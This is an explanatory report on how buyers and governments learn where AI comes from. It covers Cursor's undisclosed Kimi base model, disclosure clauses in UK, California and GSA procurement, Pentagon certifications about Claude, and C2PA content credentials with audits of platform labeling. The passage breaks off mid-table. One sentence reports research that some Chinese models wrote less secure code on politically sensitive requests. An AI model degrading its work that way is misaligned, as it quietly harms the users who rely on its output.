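A developer who goes by Fynn discovered the connection within hours, VentureBeat reported. Fynn routed the traffic between Cursor and its servers through a program on his computer that displayed each request. The model name in one request included "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". The "rl" suggested reinforcement learning, further training that rewards a model for good results. Fynn said the previous version, Composer 1.5, had blocked this kind of interception, and Cursor soon blocked it again.

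Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi. Vice president Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base" in the announcement, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it was proud that Kimi provided "the foundation" in a March 20 statement, which Willison (2026) reproduced. Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under what Moonshot called an authorized commercial partnership.

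*Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model and reports that the team chose it by testing candidates on coding knowledge, how well they predicted Cursor's own code, and how much they would cost to run. The team then trained it further on a large dataset, mostly code, before the reinforcement learning.

Cursor does not appear to have lied by omitting the base model. Nobody had asked it to declare one, and Composer 2 was in an important sense a new model. VentureBeat raised the possibility that Cursor had not at first met the license's attribution terms, but Moonshot made no such complaint. Even so, a customer with a policy against Chinese models could have read the announcement carefully and concluded that Composer 2 complied.

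An AIBOM would have helped only if Cursor had filled it in honestly. Customers never receive the weights, so they could not hash them, and after Cursor's training the hash would not have matched any on Moonshot's page anyway. If the form had asked only for the model's supplier, Cursor might truthfully have answered "Fireworks AI". The G7 element for a component "largely derived" from another would also have left room for argument. If a quarter of the computing went into the base model, a company could maintain that the result is largely its own. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) describes Composer 2.5, which Cursor released in May, as starting from the same Kimi model, with 85% of the computing spent on Cursor's own training. The more training a company adds, the easier it becomes to leave out the base model, although the new model still descends from it.

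Fynn's discovery also depended on luck. Cursor had written the label he found, and Cursor usually blocked the connection he found it through. As Fynn pointed out, a more cautious company would have changed the label, and he would have had no evidence to post. The label alone did not prove anything about the weights. The origin of Composer 2 became certain only when Cursor and Moonshot confirmed it, and their statements were also unchecked, though neither company had much reason to invent them.

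### Why buyers now ask about origin

Congress began an inquiry within weeks. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), a press release, dates the inquiry to April 2026, when the committee wrote to Anysphere. The Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published the results on November 20. They compare Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, and which Congress later set up a $5 billion program to replace. They argue that a model is harder to trace than a radio on a tower because a company can download it once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products.

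Their first finding is that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) widely, but that much of this use is hard to track, partly because a company needs no contract with the developer. Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had paid no Chinese developer, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), so little of this use appears in spending figures. Yet Airbnb uses adapted versions of the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models.

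The chairmen got most of these facts by asking the companies, so the inquiry rests largely on self-disclosure, though a company answering a congressional committee has more reason for care than one filling in a vendor's form. DoorDash counted only the model families that cost at least $5,000 to run, a threshold it set itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The exception is Composer 2, whose origin became public "only after an independent developer identified the underlying model", as the chairmen put it in a passage Bot Mutiny quotes.

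It is less clear how much a model's origin matters for safety. The chairmen argue that a developer's priorities carry over into every product built on its model, and cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request touched on politically sensitive topics. But Airbnb runs its Qwen models in the United States, which the committees accept greatly reduces the risk that customers' data will be sent to China. The chairmen also call their case studies of the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive", so these cannot show how common undisclosed use is.

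A rule against Chinese models would make origin a condition of sale, whatever risk the models pose. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen's 12 recommendations include a standard for recording where models come from, an AI bill of materials, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. An amendment posted by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June had proposed a similar bill of materials for the Defense Department, describing every model in an AI system, including the base models beneath adapted ones.

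Trump administration officials have discussed making companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to a Reuters report carried by ChinaTechNews as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The aim was to discourage reliance on the models without imposing new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing, but it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support. As with the Huawei form, the burden would fall on companies that answer honestly. Airbnb, which has already told Congress about Qwen, would have to post a notice, while a company that had adapted and renamed a Chinese model could stay silent and hope that nobody found a label like the one in Cursor's traffic.

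## AI questions in government procurement

A bill of materials describes a product, but governments also buy work, such as audits, translations and research reports. A supplier can use AI to do that work and leave no component for the buyer to scan. Some governments therefore ask suppliers about AI when they bid or after they win the contract.

The UK Government's *PPN 017* (2025) is a policy note with model questions that departments may add to a tender. In 2024 California required bidders to fill in a form, which it replaced in 2025 with a duty to give notice. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other US agencies order from, drafted a clause called *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It has since rewritten the clause twice.

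| | UK note | California since February 2025 | GSA's March 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Bidders, if the department chooses to ask | Bidders with something to report, then the contractor | The contractor, within 30 days of winning |
| About what | AI used to write the bid, and AI in the product or service | Generative AI that the supplier delivers, or uses in work that "materially impacts" the contract | "All AI systems used in performance of this contract" |
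| Duty to update | None stated | Immediate written notice | 30 days' notice before a planned material change |
| Who reads the answer | The department's commercial team | Procurement staff, then the head of IT | The contracting officer |
| Result of a wrong answer | None stated | Possible disqualification, or termination later | No remedy specific to the disclosure |

### The UK's unscored questions

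PPN 017 applies to central government departments and their agencies. It updates the UK Government's *PPN 02/24 Improving Transparency of AI use in Procurement* (2024) without changing the policy. Suppliers may use AI to write their bids, which the government compares to hiring a bid writer.

Two of the three example questions are about the bid. A supplier states whether AI helped with "any part" of it, or lists each instance, and then ticks a box to confirm that it has checked the AI's text for accuracy. The government worries that AI tools invent plausible claims, but the supplier's confirmation is itself unchecked. The other question is whether AI is part of the product or service on offer.

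The government tells departments not to score these answers or consider them when assessing a tender, though they may write and score other questions. A supplier should therefore lose no marks by answering "yes", which removes one reason to lie. But if a supplier used AI on its bid, the department may make site visits, ask for presentations or send clarification questions, so an honest "yes" can bring more work than a denial, as with the Huawei form.

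The follow-up does usefully test whether the supplier can do the job. A department can learn that from a site visit even if the supplier answered the AI question wrongly.

The question about the service is most useful for deciding on contract terms. In the government's example, a department buys a video-conferencing system whose supplier offers automatic transcription. Once the department knows this, it can forbid the supplier from training AI models on the department's meeting records.

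### California's form and what replaced it

In 2024 bidders for most California state contracts had to sign the California Department of General Services' *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Reporting and Factsheet* (2024), a disclosure form that the department revised that July. They had to state whether they or their subcontractors would be "using or offering" generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, audio or video. A bidder that ticked "yes" had to name every model and its owner, and give the version and number of parameters (the model's numerical weights). By signing, bidders also promised to file a new form if they later found unreported AI use.

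The department's bulletin *Updated Procurement Guidance Applicable to ALL Purchases* (2024) applied the disclosure requirement broadly, exempting staplers and hammers but not a refrigerator with software in it. A bidder that never returned the form faced disqualification, although staff could first allow it time to send a missing form, tick a blank box or add a signature. These steps improved completeness, but the department paid less attention to accuracy. Only the proposed winner's form went to its chief information officer, who was to assess the risk of the AI that the bidder had declared.

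The state withdrew the form in February 2025, in a bulletin also titled *Updated Procurement Guidance Applicable to ALL Purchases* (2025). Every written solicitation now includes a standard paragraph instead. A bidder must notify the state in writing if it will deliver generative AI or use it for work that materially affects a state system, the risk to the state or the performance of the contract. State lawyers wrote in *Updated Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Procurement Requirements* (2025) that the duty of notification had shifted to the bidder.

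A bidder with nothing to report now writes nothing. Its silence may mean that it uses no AI, that it judged its use immaterial, or that nobody there read the paragraph. The old form gave the state a signed "no" to hold against a bidder later. Two departments have their own forms, possibly to get signed answers again. The California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation has the *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Reporting and Factsheet* (2025), and CalRecycle, the recycling department, introduced its *(GenAI) Reporting & Questionnaire* (2025) six months after the statewide form ended.

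California's penalties for failing to disclose AI use are heavier than the UK's. Under the state's standard *IT General Provisions* (2025), a contractor must "immediately notify" the state of reportable AI, and the state can order it to stop using AI that it did not report. The state may also treat the failure to disclose as a material breach and terminate the contract, but only if that failure itself had a material impact. The state therefore can't terminate on this ground if the undisclosed AI use did no harm.

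The state also has some means of checking. *Chapter 2300* (2025) of its procurement manual requires contract managers to watch for unreported generative AI. The IT terms let the state, or a mutually accepted third party, inspect the contractor's systems and records related to the purchase, though their examples are scans for security flaws. For AI that officials rate as moderate or high risk, the California Department of Technology's *Generative AI (GenAI) Special Provisions* (2025) require a digital watermark or similar label on generated content that materially affects what the contractor delivers. Officials make that rating only when they know about the AI, so a contractor that doesn't disclose its AI use also avoids the labeling rule.

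More self-attestation may follow. In March 2026 the Governor of California (2026) gave two departments 120 days to recommend new certifications in which companies would "attest to and explain" their safeguards.

### The GSA clause from draft to final text

GSA's March draft had the broadest wording of the three. It would have required a contractor to list, within 30 days of winning a contract, all the AI systems it used to perform the work, and to state whether anyone had modified them to comply with rules other than the federal government's. The contractor would also have been responsible for the AI of every company that supplied, ran or licensed a system, including companies it had no direct contract with.

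The same draft banned foreign AI, including any component that a non-US entity had developed, so a contractor that listed such a component would have reported its own breach. The draft included no specific remedy for a false or incomplete list. GSA would have had to rely on general contract law and the laws against false claims. The draft let GSA suspend an AI system with performance problems, and recover the cost of removing a system if it ended the contract because that system broke the draft's "unbiased AI principles". GSA could run its own tests on the AI at any time, but those tests could not reveal AI that the contractor had left off its list.

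GSA had tied the draft to Refresh 31, an update to the Multiple Award Schedule contracts that agencies order from, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. After companies objected, GSA left the clause out of that update and extended the comment period to April 3. On June 17 it published a second draft in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), with comments due by August 3. That version covered only large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and only when they processed government data. It exempted incidental functions and AI embedded in commercial products, according to PubKGroup.

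GSA issued the final text of the clause at the end of September as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its regulations before it makes a formal rule. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause stays in force as policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it a formal rule, a step that will bring another round of public comment. The clause took effect on October 19, and GSA scheduled it to be added to Schedule contracts through Refresh 34 on November 6.

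The clause now applies when the government buys a language model, or a chatbot or document tool with such a model as a material feature, and government data passes through it. Contracts omit the clause when the contractor uses language models only in its internal systems, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Will adds one exception, for tools that the contracting officer specifically identifies. The clause therefore normally excludes a consultant's or builder's own office software, which the March wording would have covered.

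Where the clause applies, GSA still depends heavily on suppliers' word. Contractors must report material violations within 72 hours, and they show compliance partly through attestations from their subcontractors.

### The objection to "all AI systems"

The Coalition for Government Procurement, which represents companies that sell to the federal government, makes the most detailed case against the March wording in its *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*. It argues that AI is becoming a layer beneath databases, cloud services and operating systems rather than a separate product, so a contractor cannot list every place where AI is involved in its work. It adds that a contractor cannot give 30 days' notice of changes to a hosted model, because the company that runs the model updates it continuously, often without telling anyone.

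The Coalition proposed sorting AI use into tiers:

- Incidental use is AI embedded in commercial tools.
- Supporting use is a custom workflow that helps the contractor but does not drive what it delivers.
- Core use is AI that directly produces the contract's outputs or makes decisions.

Under the Coalition's proposal, the clause would cover only core use. The Coalition's members have an obvious interest in a narrow rule. Contractors may not know about some AI use, which is a good reason to exempt incidental use but a poor reason to exempt supporting use. A contractor may well not know what AI runs inside its database software, but it does know about a custom workflow that it built or paid for, and could disclose it in one line.

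### One report, drafted with an assistant

Suppose a government department hires a consultancy to write a report on hospital waiting times. An analyst drafts it in an ordinary word processor with its AI assistant on. For most of the report, the assistant only finishes her sentences. On the last day, she pastes in unpublished interview notes that the department supplied, and the assistant writes the summary. She edits it, and her manager reads the whole report before it goes out.

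| Wording | Must the consultancy report the assistant? |
|---|---|
| UK question about the service | Yes, if it expects to use the assistant when it bids |
| California's 2024 form | Yes |
| California's current notice | Probably, but it could argue otherwise |
| GSA's March draft | Yes, if its contract contains the clause |
| The Coalition's tiers | No for most of the report, yes for the summary |
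| GSA's final clause | No |

The consultancy would answer the UK question months before the analyst starts writing. If its IT staff turn on the assistant after the award, a truthful "no" becomes false, and the note does not require the consultancy to correct it.

A bidder could easily have answered "yes" on California's old form, but the next box was for the number of parameters, which developers of commercial assistants often keep secret. A careful bidder would have had to leave that box blank or guess.

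Whether a contractor must give California's current notice depends on the meaning of "materially impacts". *Artificial Intelligence Introduction*, in the state's administrative manual, says that AI work materially impacts a contract's performance if failing to do that work properly would be a material breach. The report is the whole contract here, so by that definition the consultancy should give notice. But one of the state's examples of such work is drafting reports "without human review", which suggests that a reviewed draft does not count. Another is using AI to examine non-public data, which suggests that the analyst's use of the pasted notes does count. The consultancy has to decide all this for itself, and the contract manager cannot see how carefully anyone reviewed the summary or that the analyst pasted in the notes.

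The Coalition's tiers work well for whole systems but badly for a general-purpose assistant. The same assistant is incidental when it finishes sentences, because it is then an embedded commercial tool, and core when it writes the summary, because it then directly produces part of the deliverable. The Coalition's letter also proposes a different test, under which contractors would disclose any AI system that processes government data. Under this test, processing the interview notes would make the assistant reportable, except that the letter exempts commercial tools that contractors use incidentally.

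GSA's final clause is the easiest to apply, because the department is buying a report and the assistant stays inside the consultancy. The clause would cover the same word processor if the department bought it for its own staff to use on its own documents. But the riskiest thing in the example is that the department's unpublished notes went into another company's AI system. As Wiley and Will describe the clause, a contractor can do that without triggering it unless the contracting officer named the tool in advance.

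Will reports that Nvidia, the chipmaker, told GSA over the summer that obligations should "follow the data". GSA adopted that idea for the AI it buys. On the same principle, a buyer could ask service contractors whether any of its non-public information will go into an AI system. The consultancy could answer that without deciding what is material, and could give its analysts a clear matching instruction.

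### What a "no" tells the buyer

A broad question spares suppliers from judging which uses matter, but the answers are of little use once most suppliers use AI. Suppose that 90 of 100 consultancies work with an assistant like the analyst's, and that 60% of those 90 answer "no", some because they never thought of the word processor as AI. The buyer receives 64 "no" answers, and 54 of them, or 84%, are false. In the earlier example of the banned component, the same rate of denial made only 20% of the "none" answers false, because only 30 of 100 vendors had the component. The 36 "yes" answers are all true, but the buyer could already have assumed that almost any bidder used AI.

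A narrow question avoids this by covering fewer suppliers, but it lets them decide what counts as AI use, and they have a reason to say theirs doesn't.

Neither PPN 017 nor California's procurement manual gives figures on how many suppliers report AI, how often their answers change a buyer's decision or how often those answers prove wrong. California could produce some of these figures. Its buyers must begin the description of every generative AI purchase in the state's contract registry with "GenAI", so officials can count the purchases they know about. Contract managers who discover unreported AI must take the case to their chief information officer. A count of those cases would show that some suppliers had failed to report, but a low count could mean that few managers looked.

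A better test would check suppliers that reported no AI use. The state could pick 100 of their finished contracts at random and use document histories, software licenses and staff interviews to find out in how many the supplier had used reportable AI. For IT contracts, it already has the right to inspect the relevant records. If five of the 100 involved unreported AI, the state could reasonably rely on a supplier's not reporting AI use in low-risk work. If 60 did, the notice would do little beyond giving the state grounds to act against suppliers that someone else had caught.

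## Certifying that a contractor does not use Claude

In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and by summer defense contractors were receiving forms to certify that they did not use its products. A contractor that reports using Claude usually also has to promise to remove it, whereas a supplier that tells a UK department it uses AI loses no marks for saying so.

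The government argues that a model whose maker restricts its military uses could fail in the middle of an operation. Anthropic argues that the government is punishing it for refusing to allow Claude's use in autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans.

### Two statutes with different reach

Hegseth acted under two laws. Congress passed the first, section 3252 of Title 10, in 2010 out of concern about attacks on military networks. It lets the secretary exclude a company from supplying national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding troops. According to A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*, government lawyers agreed in court that this law would still allow a contractor to use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write software for such a system.

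The other law, section 4713 of Title 41, covers information technology in defense contracts much more broadly. It works mainly through a standard contract clause, FAR 52.204-30, which bars an excluded company's products "as part of the performance" of a contract, even if the contractor never delivers them to the government. The contractor must make a reasonable inquiry, report any use within three business days and, within ten, submit a plan for dealing with it. It may ask for a waiver, and the clause does not cover work unrelated to federal contracts, as Mayer Brown noted in March.

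Hegseth had also posted on X on February 27 that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The three bans differ most on the uses that an ordinary contractor is likely to have:

| | Claude supplied for a national security system | Claude Code used to write software for the Pentagon | Claude used for civilian clients | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
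| Hegseth's post | Banned | Banned | Banned | Struck down |
| Section 3252 | Banned | Allowed | Allowed | Struck down |
| Section 4713 | Banned | Arguably banned | Allowed | In force |

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, which reached opposite results. On August 27, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the federal district court in San Francisco struck down the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's post but left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government would probably appeal.

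On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation, by a 2–1 vote according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the court had not announced a decision by November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because, since 2018, the full court had reversed three major rulings that had favored the executive.

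Contractors therefore still face the broader of the two designations, but it is less clear what duties come with it. The clause refers to exclusion orders under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026) noted in April that the government had issued no such order against Anthropic. In July, Mayer Brown wrote only that the designation "may trigger" the duties to inquire and report.

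### From a memo to a form

On February 25, before it had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, the Pentagon asked Boeing and Lockheed Martin to assess how much they relied on Claude, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In early March its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered Anthropic's products removed from Pentagon systems within 180 days and extended the ban to all defense industry contracts. She reissued the memo on April 2, the day a preliminary injunction against the section 3252 designation took effect. The new version moved the deadline to September 29 and dropped the description of Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

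*GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026), which the drone maker General Atomics sent to its suppliers in April, still used the phrase that Davies had dropped. The company told them to review her memo and their own orders, take appropriate measures "as needed", and answer any later inquiry quickly and accurately. Suppliers could not tell from the letter whether a Claude subscription in their marketing department was a problem.

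On July 9 the Air Force Research Laboratory went further and told contractors to look for Anthropic products anywhere in their systems, report them by August 1 through a public web form, and remove them by September 1. Government lawyers had already accepted in court that contractors could keep using Claude for commercial work, so the laboratory was asking for more than the law required.

Other offices sent their own forms, some under contracts that did not contain the relevant clause. The simplest forms had two boxes, and Mayer Brown's lawyers thought a contractor could tick one of these forms either way. This invented sentence shows how: "The contractor does / does not certify that it uses no Anthropic products." A company without Claude should tick "does", but a clerk there who remembers the Huawei form may think the question is about use and tick "does not". A company that uses Claude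 and reads the sentence correctly will also tick "does not", so an official who receives both forms cannot tell them apart.

Prime contractors, the companies that deal directly with the government, then wrote versions for their subcontractors. Some of these forms offered only two choices. The subcontractor could certify "verified absence" after a comprehensive audit, or report that it had found Anthropic products and commit to removing them all by a fixed date. A company that supplies several primes could receive several different forms in one week.

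Many of the longer questionnaires cite the False Statements Act, which makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. Courts have applied it to statements that reached an agency through another company, so it may cover a subcontractor that signs a prime contractor's form. Mayer Brown warns that even a careless answer can carry "real exposure", but an honest mistake is not a crime under this act. Those most at risk are people who know an answer is false or who certify an audit that nobody carried out.

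### One subcontractor's answers

Suppose a twenty-person firm writes software that schedules aircraft maintenance for an Air Force prime contractor, under a subcontract that includes FAR 52.204-30. The firm also builds websites for hotels. In July the prime contractor sends the firm's owner a questionnaire due August 1.

She first searches the accounts and finds no payment to Anthropic. This proves little, because her programmers use a coding tool that can send requests to several companies' models, and the firm pays only the tool's maker. The security company PromptArmor says that GitHub's Copilot CLI, for example, lets each user choose Claude, and that some such tools may not let an administrator block Anthropic's models.

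She then asks the programmers. Two of them chose Claude for parts of the scheduling program in May and June. A third let the tool choose the model and doesn't know which one it used. If the tool logs the model used for each request, she can find out. Otherwise she can't, because the finished code looks the same either way.

The cloud supplier is harder to check because its models run on its own servers. National Law Review's *The Government's Attempted Anthropic Ban* (2026) advises contractors to check whether the cloud services and software they buy include Claude, and whether they can turn it off or switch to another model. She should also ask the supplier to tell her before its answer changes. Suppose the supplier replies that its hosting service uses no Anthropic model, but its document search does unless the customer picks another. Her staff have used that search on maintenance manuals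 for months, so the firm has been using Claude without knowing it. The supplier doesn't say which AI tools its own engineers use.

She can now answer the questions that, according to Mayer Brown, primes typically ask:

| Question | Her honest answer | Her evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does the firm use Anthropic products on this contract? | Yes, in the coding tool and the document search | Programmers' memories, possibly a log, and the supplier's email |
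| Does the delivered software contain or call Anthropic technology? | No | The firm's source code |
| Does any vendor use Anthropic in delivering the work? | Yes, in the document search; otherwise unknown | The supplier's email |
| Does the firm plan to adopt Anthropic products? | Not for this contract | Her own intentions |
| Can the firm remove them, and by when? | Yes, once she changes two settings | The tool's and the supplier's documentation |

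If the prime contractor had asked only whether the delivered software uses Claude, she could truthfully have answered "no", even though Claude wrote part of it. The question about plans is the hardest for others to check, because an intention may leave no record. She can also change her mind the following week without having lied.

The coding tool also raises a legal question. Government lawyers accepted this kind of use under section 3252, but A&O Shearman warns that an aggressive reading of "as part of the performance" could cover it under section 4713. If she takes the cautious view, she has to report it within three business days of the discovery and can't wait for the prime's August deadline.

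Some primes offer two choices, and neither would suit her. She cannot certify that she has verified Claude's absence, because she found it in two places. Even after she blocks it, she could not truthfully claim a comprehensive audit of her vendors, because she has only an email from one of them. The other choice would commit her to removing every Anthropic product by a fixed date, which might include the tools she uses for hotel websites and whatever the cloud supplier's engineers use.

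Mayer Brown advises contractors in this position to write a narrower answer that names the contract, the clause, the products and the limits of the review. Hers might read:

> We reviewed our work on this subcontract from March 3 to July 24, 2026. Two programmers used Claude through a coding tool to write parts of the scheduling program, and a third may have done so. We also used a document search that ran on Claude. We blocked Claude in both on July 24. The delivered program does not call any Anthropic model. We relied on our cloud supplier's written description of its services and have not verified it. We do not know which AI tools its staff use. This statement does not cover our work for civilian clients.

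She could safely sign this, because every sentence describes something she did, found or does not know. If removing Claude delays the work, she should also record the extra labor, since the firm may be able to claim the cost.

The prime may still not accept the statement, because it has its own deadline and a competitor's ticked box is easier to process than a paragraph of qualifications. If the prime then has to give the Air Force a single yes or no, the Air Force won't see her qualifications.

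She could avoid part of the problem by dropping Claude from the whole business. Lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider this after the September ruling, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. She would no longer have to separate defense work from hotel work, and her answers about her own staff would be more reliable. But she would be extending the government's ban to work the law doesn't cover, and she would still depend on the supplier's email.

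### No public sign of enforcement

As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public reports of audits, proven false answers or penalties involving these certificates. The Pentagon has not explained how it checks the forms, and neither it nor the Air Force laboratory answered Breaking Defense's questions in July.

The lack of cases so far is weak evidence that the certificates are true, because the department-wide deadline passed only on September 29. MORSECORP's false cybersecurity score was on file for more than two years before the government served its subpoena.

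The differences between forms will also make false answers harder to punish. A contractor could argue that it misread an ambiguous box, or that it thought a question about "use" covered only what it delivered. It would have less success excusing a false answer on the ground that a court later struck down one of the designations, because the Supreme Court held in 1969 that people may not lie in answer to a question even if the government had no right to ask it.

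An investigator would also struggle to detect a false answer. If the owner had ticked "verified absence", nothing in the scheduling program itself would show that she was wrong. The evidence would be in the coding tool's logs, the cloud supplier's records and her programmers' memories. Any of the programmers could report her, as a whistleblower did at MORSECORP.

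## Content credentials on images, audio and video

An image, audio recording or video can carry a signed statement of which AI tool made it, unlike most finished programs. The main standard for these statements, called content credentials, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

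Content credentials usually change who discloses the use of AI. On many social media sites, the person who uploads an AI-made picture can tick a box to disclose it, but that person may want to pass the picture off as real. The company behind the image generator has less reason to hide the picture's origin, and its software can add the disclosure automatically.

### One flooded street

In an invented example, a volunteer at a flood-relief charity asks an AI image generator for a photorealistic picture of a flooded shopping street. The generator embeds a record in the file, called a manifest, which C2PA (2025) describes in *C2PA Content Credentials Explained*. It builds the manifest in four steps:

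1. It writes assertions, the individual statements in the record. One states that the generator created the picture with a trained AI model. Others can give the tool's name and the time.
2. It computes a hash of the picture and stores it as another assertion, called a hard binding, so that any later change to the picture will show.
3. It gathers the assertions into a claim and signs the claim with the toolmaker's secret key.
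4. If it is online, it gets a signed timestamp from an independent service, so that the record can outlast the toolmaker's certificate.

C2PA defines 20 standard assertions, but a manifest needs only two of them, a list of actions and the hard binding.

The toolmaker needs a certificate to connect its signing key to a known product. It gets one from a certificate authority, a company that checks applicants and vouches for their keys. Web browsers use the same system to check websites. C2PA publishes a trust list of the authorities it accepts.

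If the volunteer crops the picture in an editing program that supports the standard, the program writes a new manifest and lists the earlier version as an "ingredient", so the file contains a record of its history.

Anyone can load the file into a validator, a program that checks the signature, recomputes the hash and looks for the signer's authority on the trust list. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) calls a credential "valid" if nobody has tampered with the file or its record, and "trusted" if the signer is also on the list. The volunteer's picture could produce any of these results:

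| Version of the picture | Validator's result |
|---|---|
| The generator's own file | Trusted |
| The same picture from a generator that is not on the trust list | Valid |
| The file after someone brightens it in a program that leaves the old record in place | Invalid |
| A screenshot of the file | No credential found |
| A genuine photograph of a real flood, taken on an older phone | No credential found |

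Most people never open a validator, so what they learn depends on the site where they see the picture. When a user uploads a file, TikTok reads its credential and adds an "AI-generated" label. LinkedIn puts a "cr" icon on the picture, and clicking it shows the tool and the certificate's owner. But LinkedIn removes the credential from the copy it displays, so a reader cannot run that copy through a validator, according to *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* by IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry. Web browsers show nothing unless the reader installs an extension.

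### Intact, recognized and true

A validator checks the hash and signature to see whether the record is intact, and the trust list to see whether C2PA recognizes the signer. Like any signature check, this can't show whether the record is true. C2PA and its critics both acknowledge this. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a security analysis that finds the C2PA specifications inadequate, describes credentials as "provenance signals, not proof of authenticity".

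The record on the flooded street is true because the toolmaker's software filled it in accurately. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) showed that a file can also carry a valid credential that doesn't mention AI while a watermark in the same file identifies it as AI-generated.

Even a complete and accurate record covers only how somebody made the file. If the charity posted a real photograph of a 2019 flood with the caption "this morning", the credential would still pass every check. A reader who opened the record might notice the date, but most readers would see only the caption.

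### What the conformance program tests

A toolmaker gets onto the trust list through C2PA's conformance program, which began on June 4, 2025, and assesses generators, validators and certificate authorities. The toolmaker signs a legal agreement and submits evidence that its product writes or reads credentials correctly and meets C2PA's security requirements. For a generator, these requirements cover how well it protects the picture and its assertions, the system that builds the record, and the signing key. The certificate authority examines the product's design and current state, then records a security level in the certificate so that anyone relying on it can tell how well the key is protected.

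A toolmaker that passes the program's tests has shown that its software can make an intact, recognizable record, but nobody checks the individual statements that the software later signs. C2PA runs the program itself, and several of the companies that steer C2PA make the kinds of products it assesses.

By May 14, 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. C2PA warns buyers that there is a queue. Toolmakers outside the program may still "self-assert" that they meet the standard, so a buyer may have to rely on the vendor's own claim about the software that signs the disclosures. C2PA advises buyers to ask these vendors for a demonstration.

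### The case for credentials

Unlike a tick-box, a credential doesn't rely on the volunteer's memory, and any platform can read it by machine. Software that guesses from a picture's appearance, by contrast, can misjudge both real and AI-made images.

News organizations mostly want credentials to show that a picture is theirs and unaltered. France Télévisions, the French public broadcaster, signs its daily news broadcasts. Under an extension to the standard, a publisher can add its own signed identity to the toolmaker's record, so a reader who finds the clip on another site can trace it to the publisher. IPTC keeps a list of verified news publishers for this purpose but does not judge the quality or truth of what they publish.

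Governments have similar reasons. In January 2025 the U.S. Department of Defense's *Content Credentials* presented wide adoption as a way to prevent further erosion of trust in media. The UK Government announced a trial of the credentials on some of its own material in October 2026, in Government Communications' *Content Credentials*.

Tech Policy Press' *What it now takes to establish a fact* reports that participants at a June 2026 event described the standard as difficult to implement successfully. Publishers' own systems often strip the record when they resize a picture for phones, and each resized version needs its own signature. Newsrooms must also protect their sources, which can mean removing a sensitive detail such as a location. Few tools yet let an editor delete a single detail, so IPTC recommends that publishers remove the whole record and sign a new one. This protects the source,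 but readers then have to rely on the publisher's account of everything that happened before publication.

### Whether platforms pass the label on

A credential helps ordinary viewers only if the platform uses it to label the file. Three audits tested whether platforms do this by uploading AI-made files and counting the labels.

In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms labeled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest had the highest labeling rate for images, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label files made with their own generators.

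Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a second audit of more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, carried out in March 2026. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of generators in September, with fewer files. They asked ten AI tools for a realistic image and video of a person walking down a street and got 17 files. They uploaded the files to four platforms from an empty account and checked for labels after 24 hours.

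| Platform | Labeled in March 2026 | Labeled in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |
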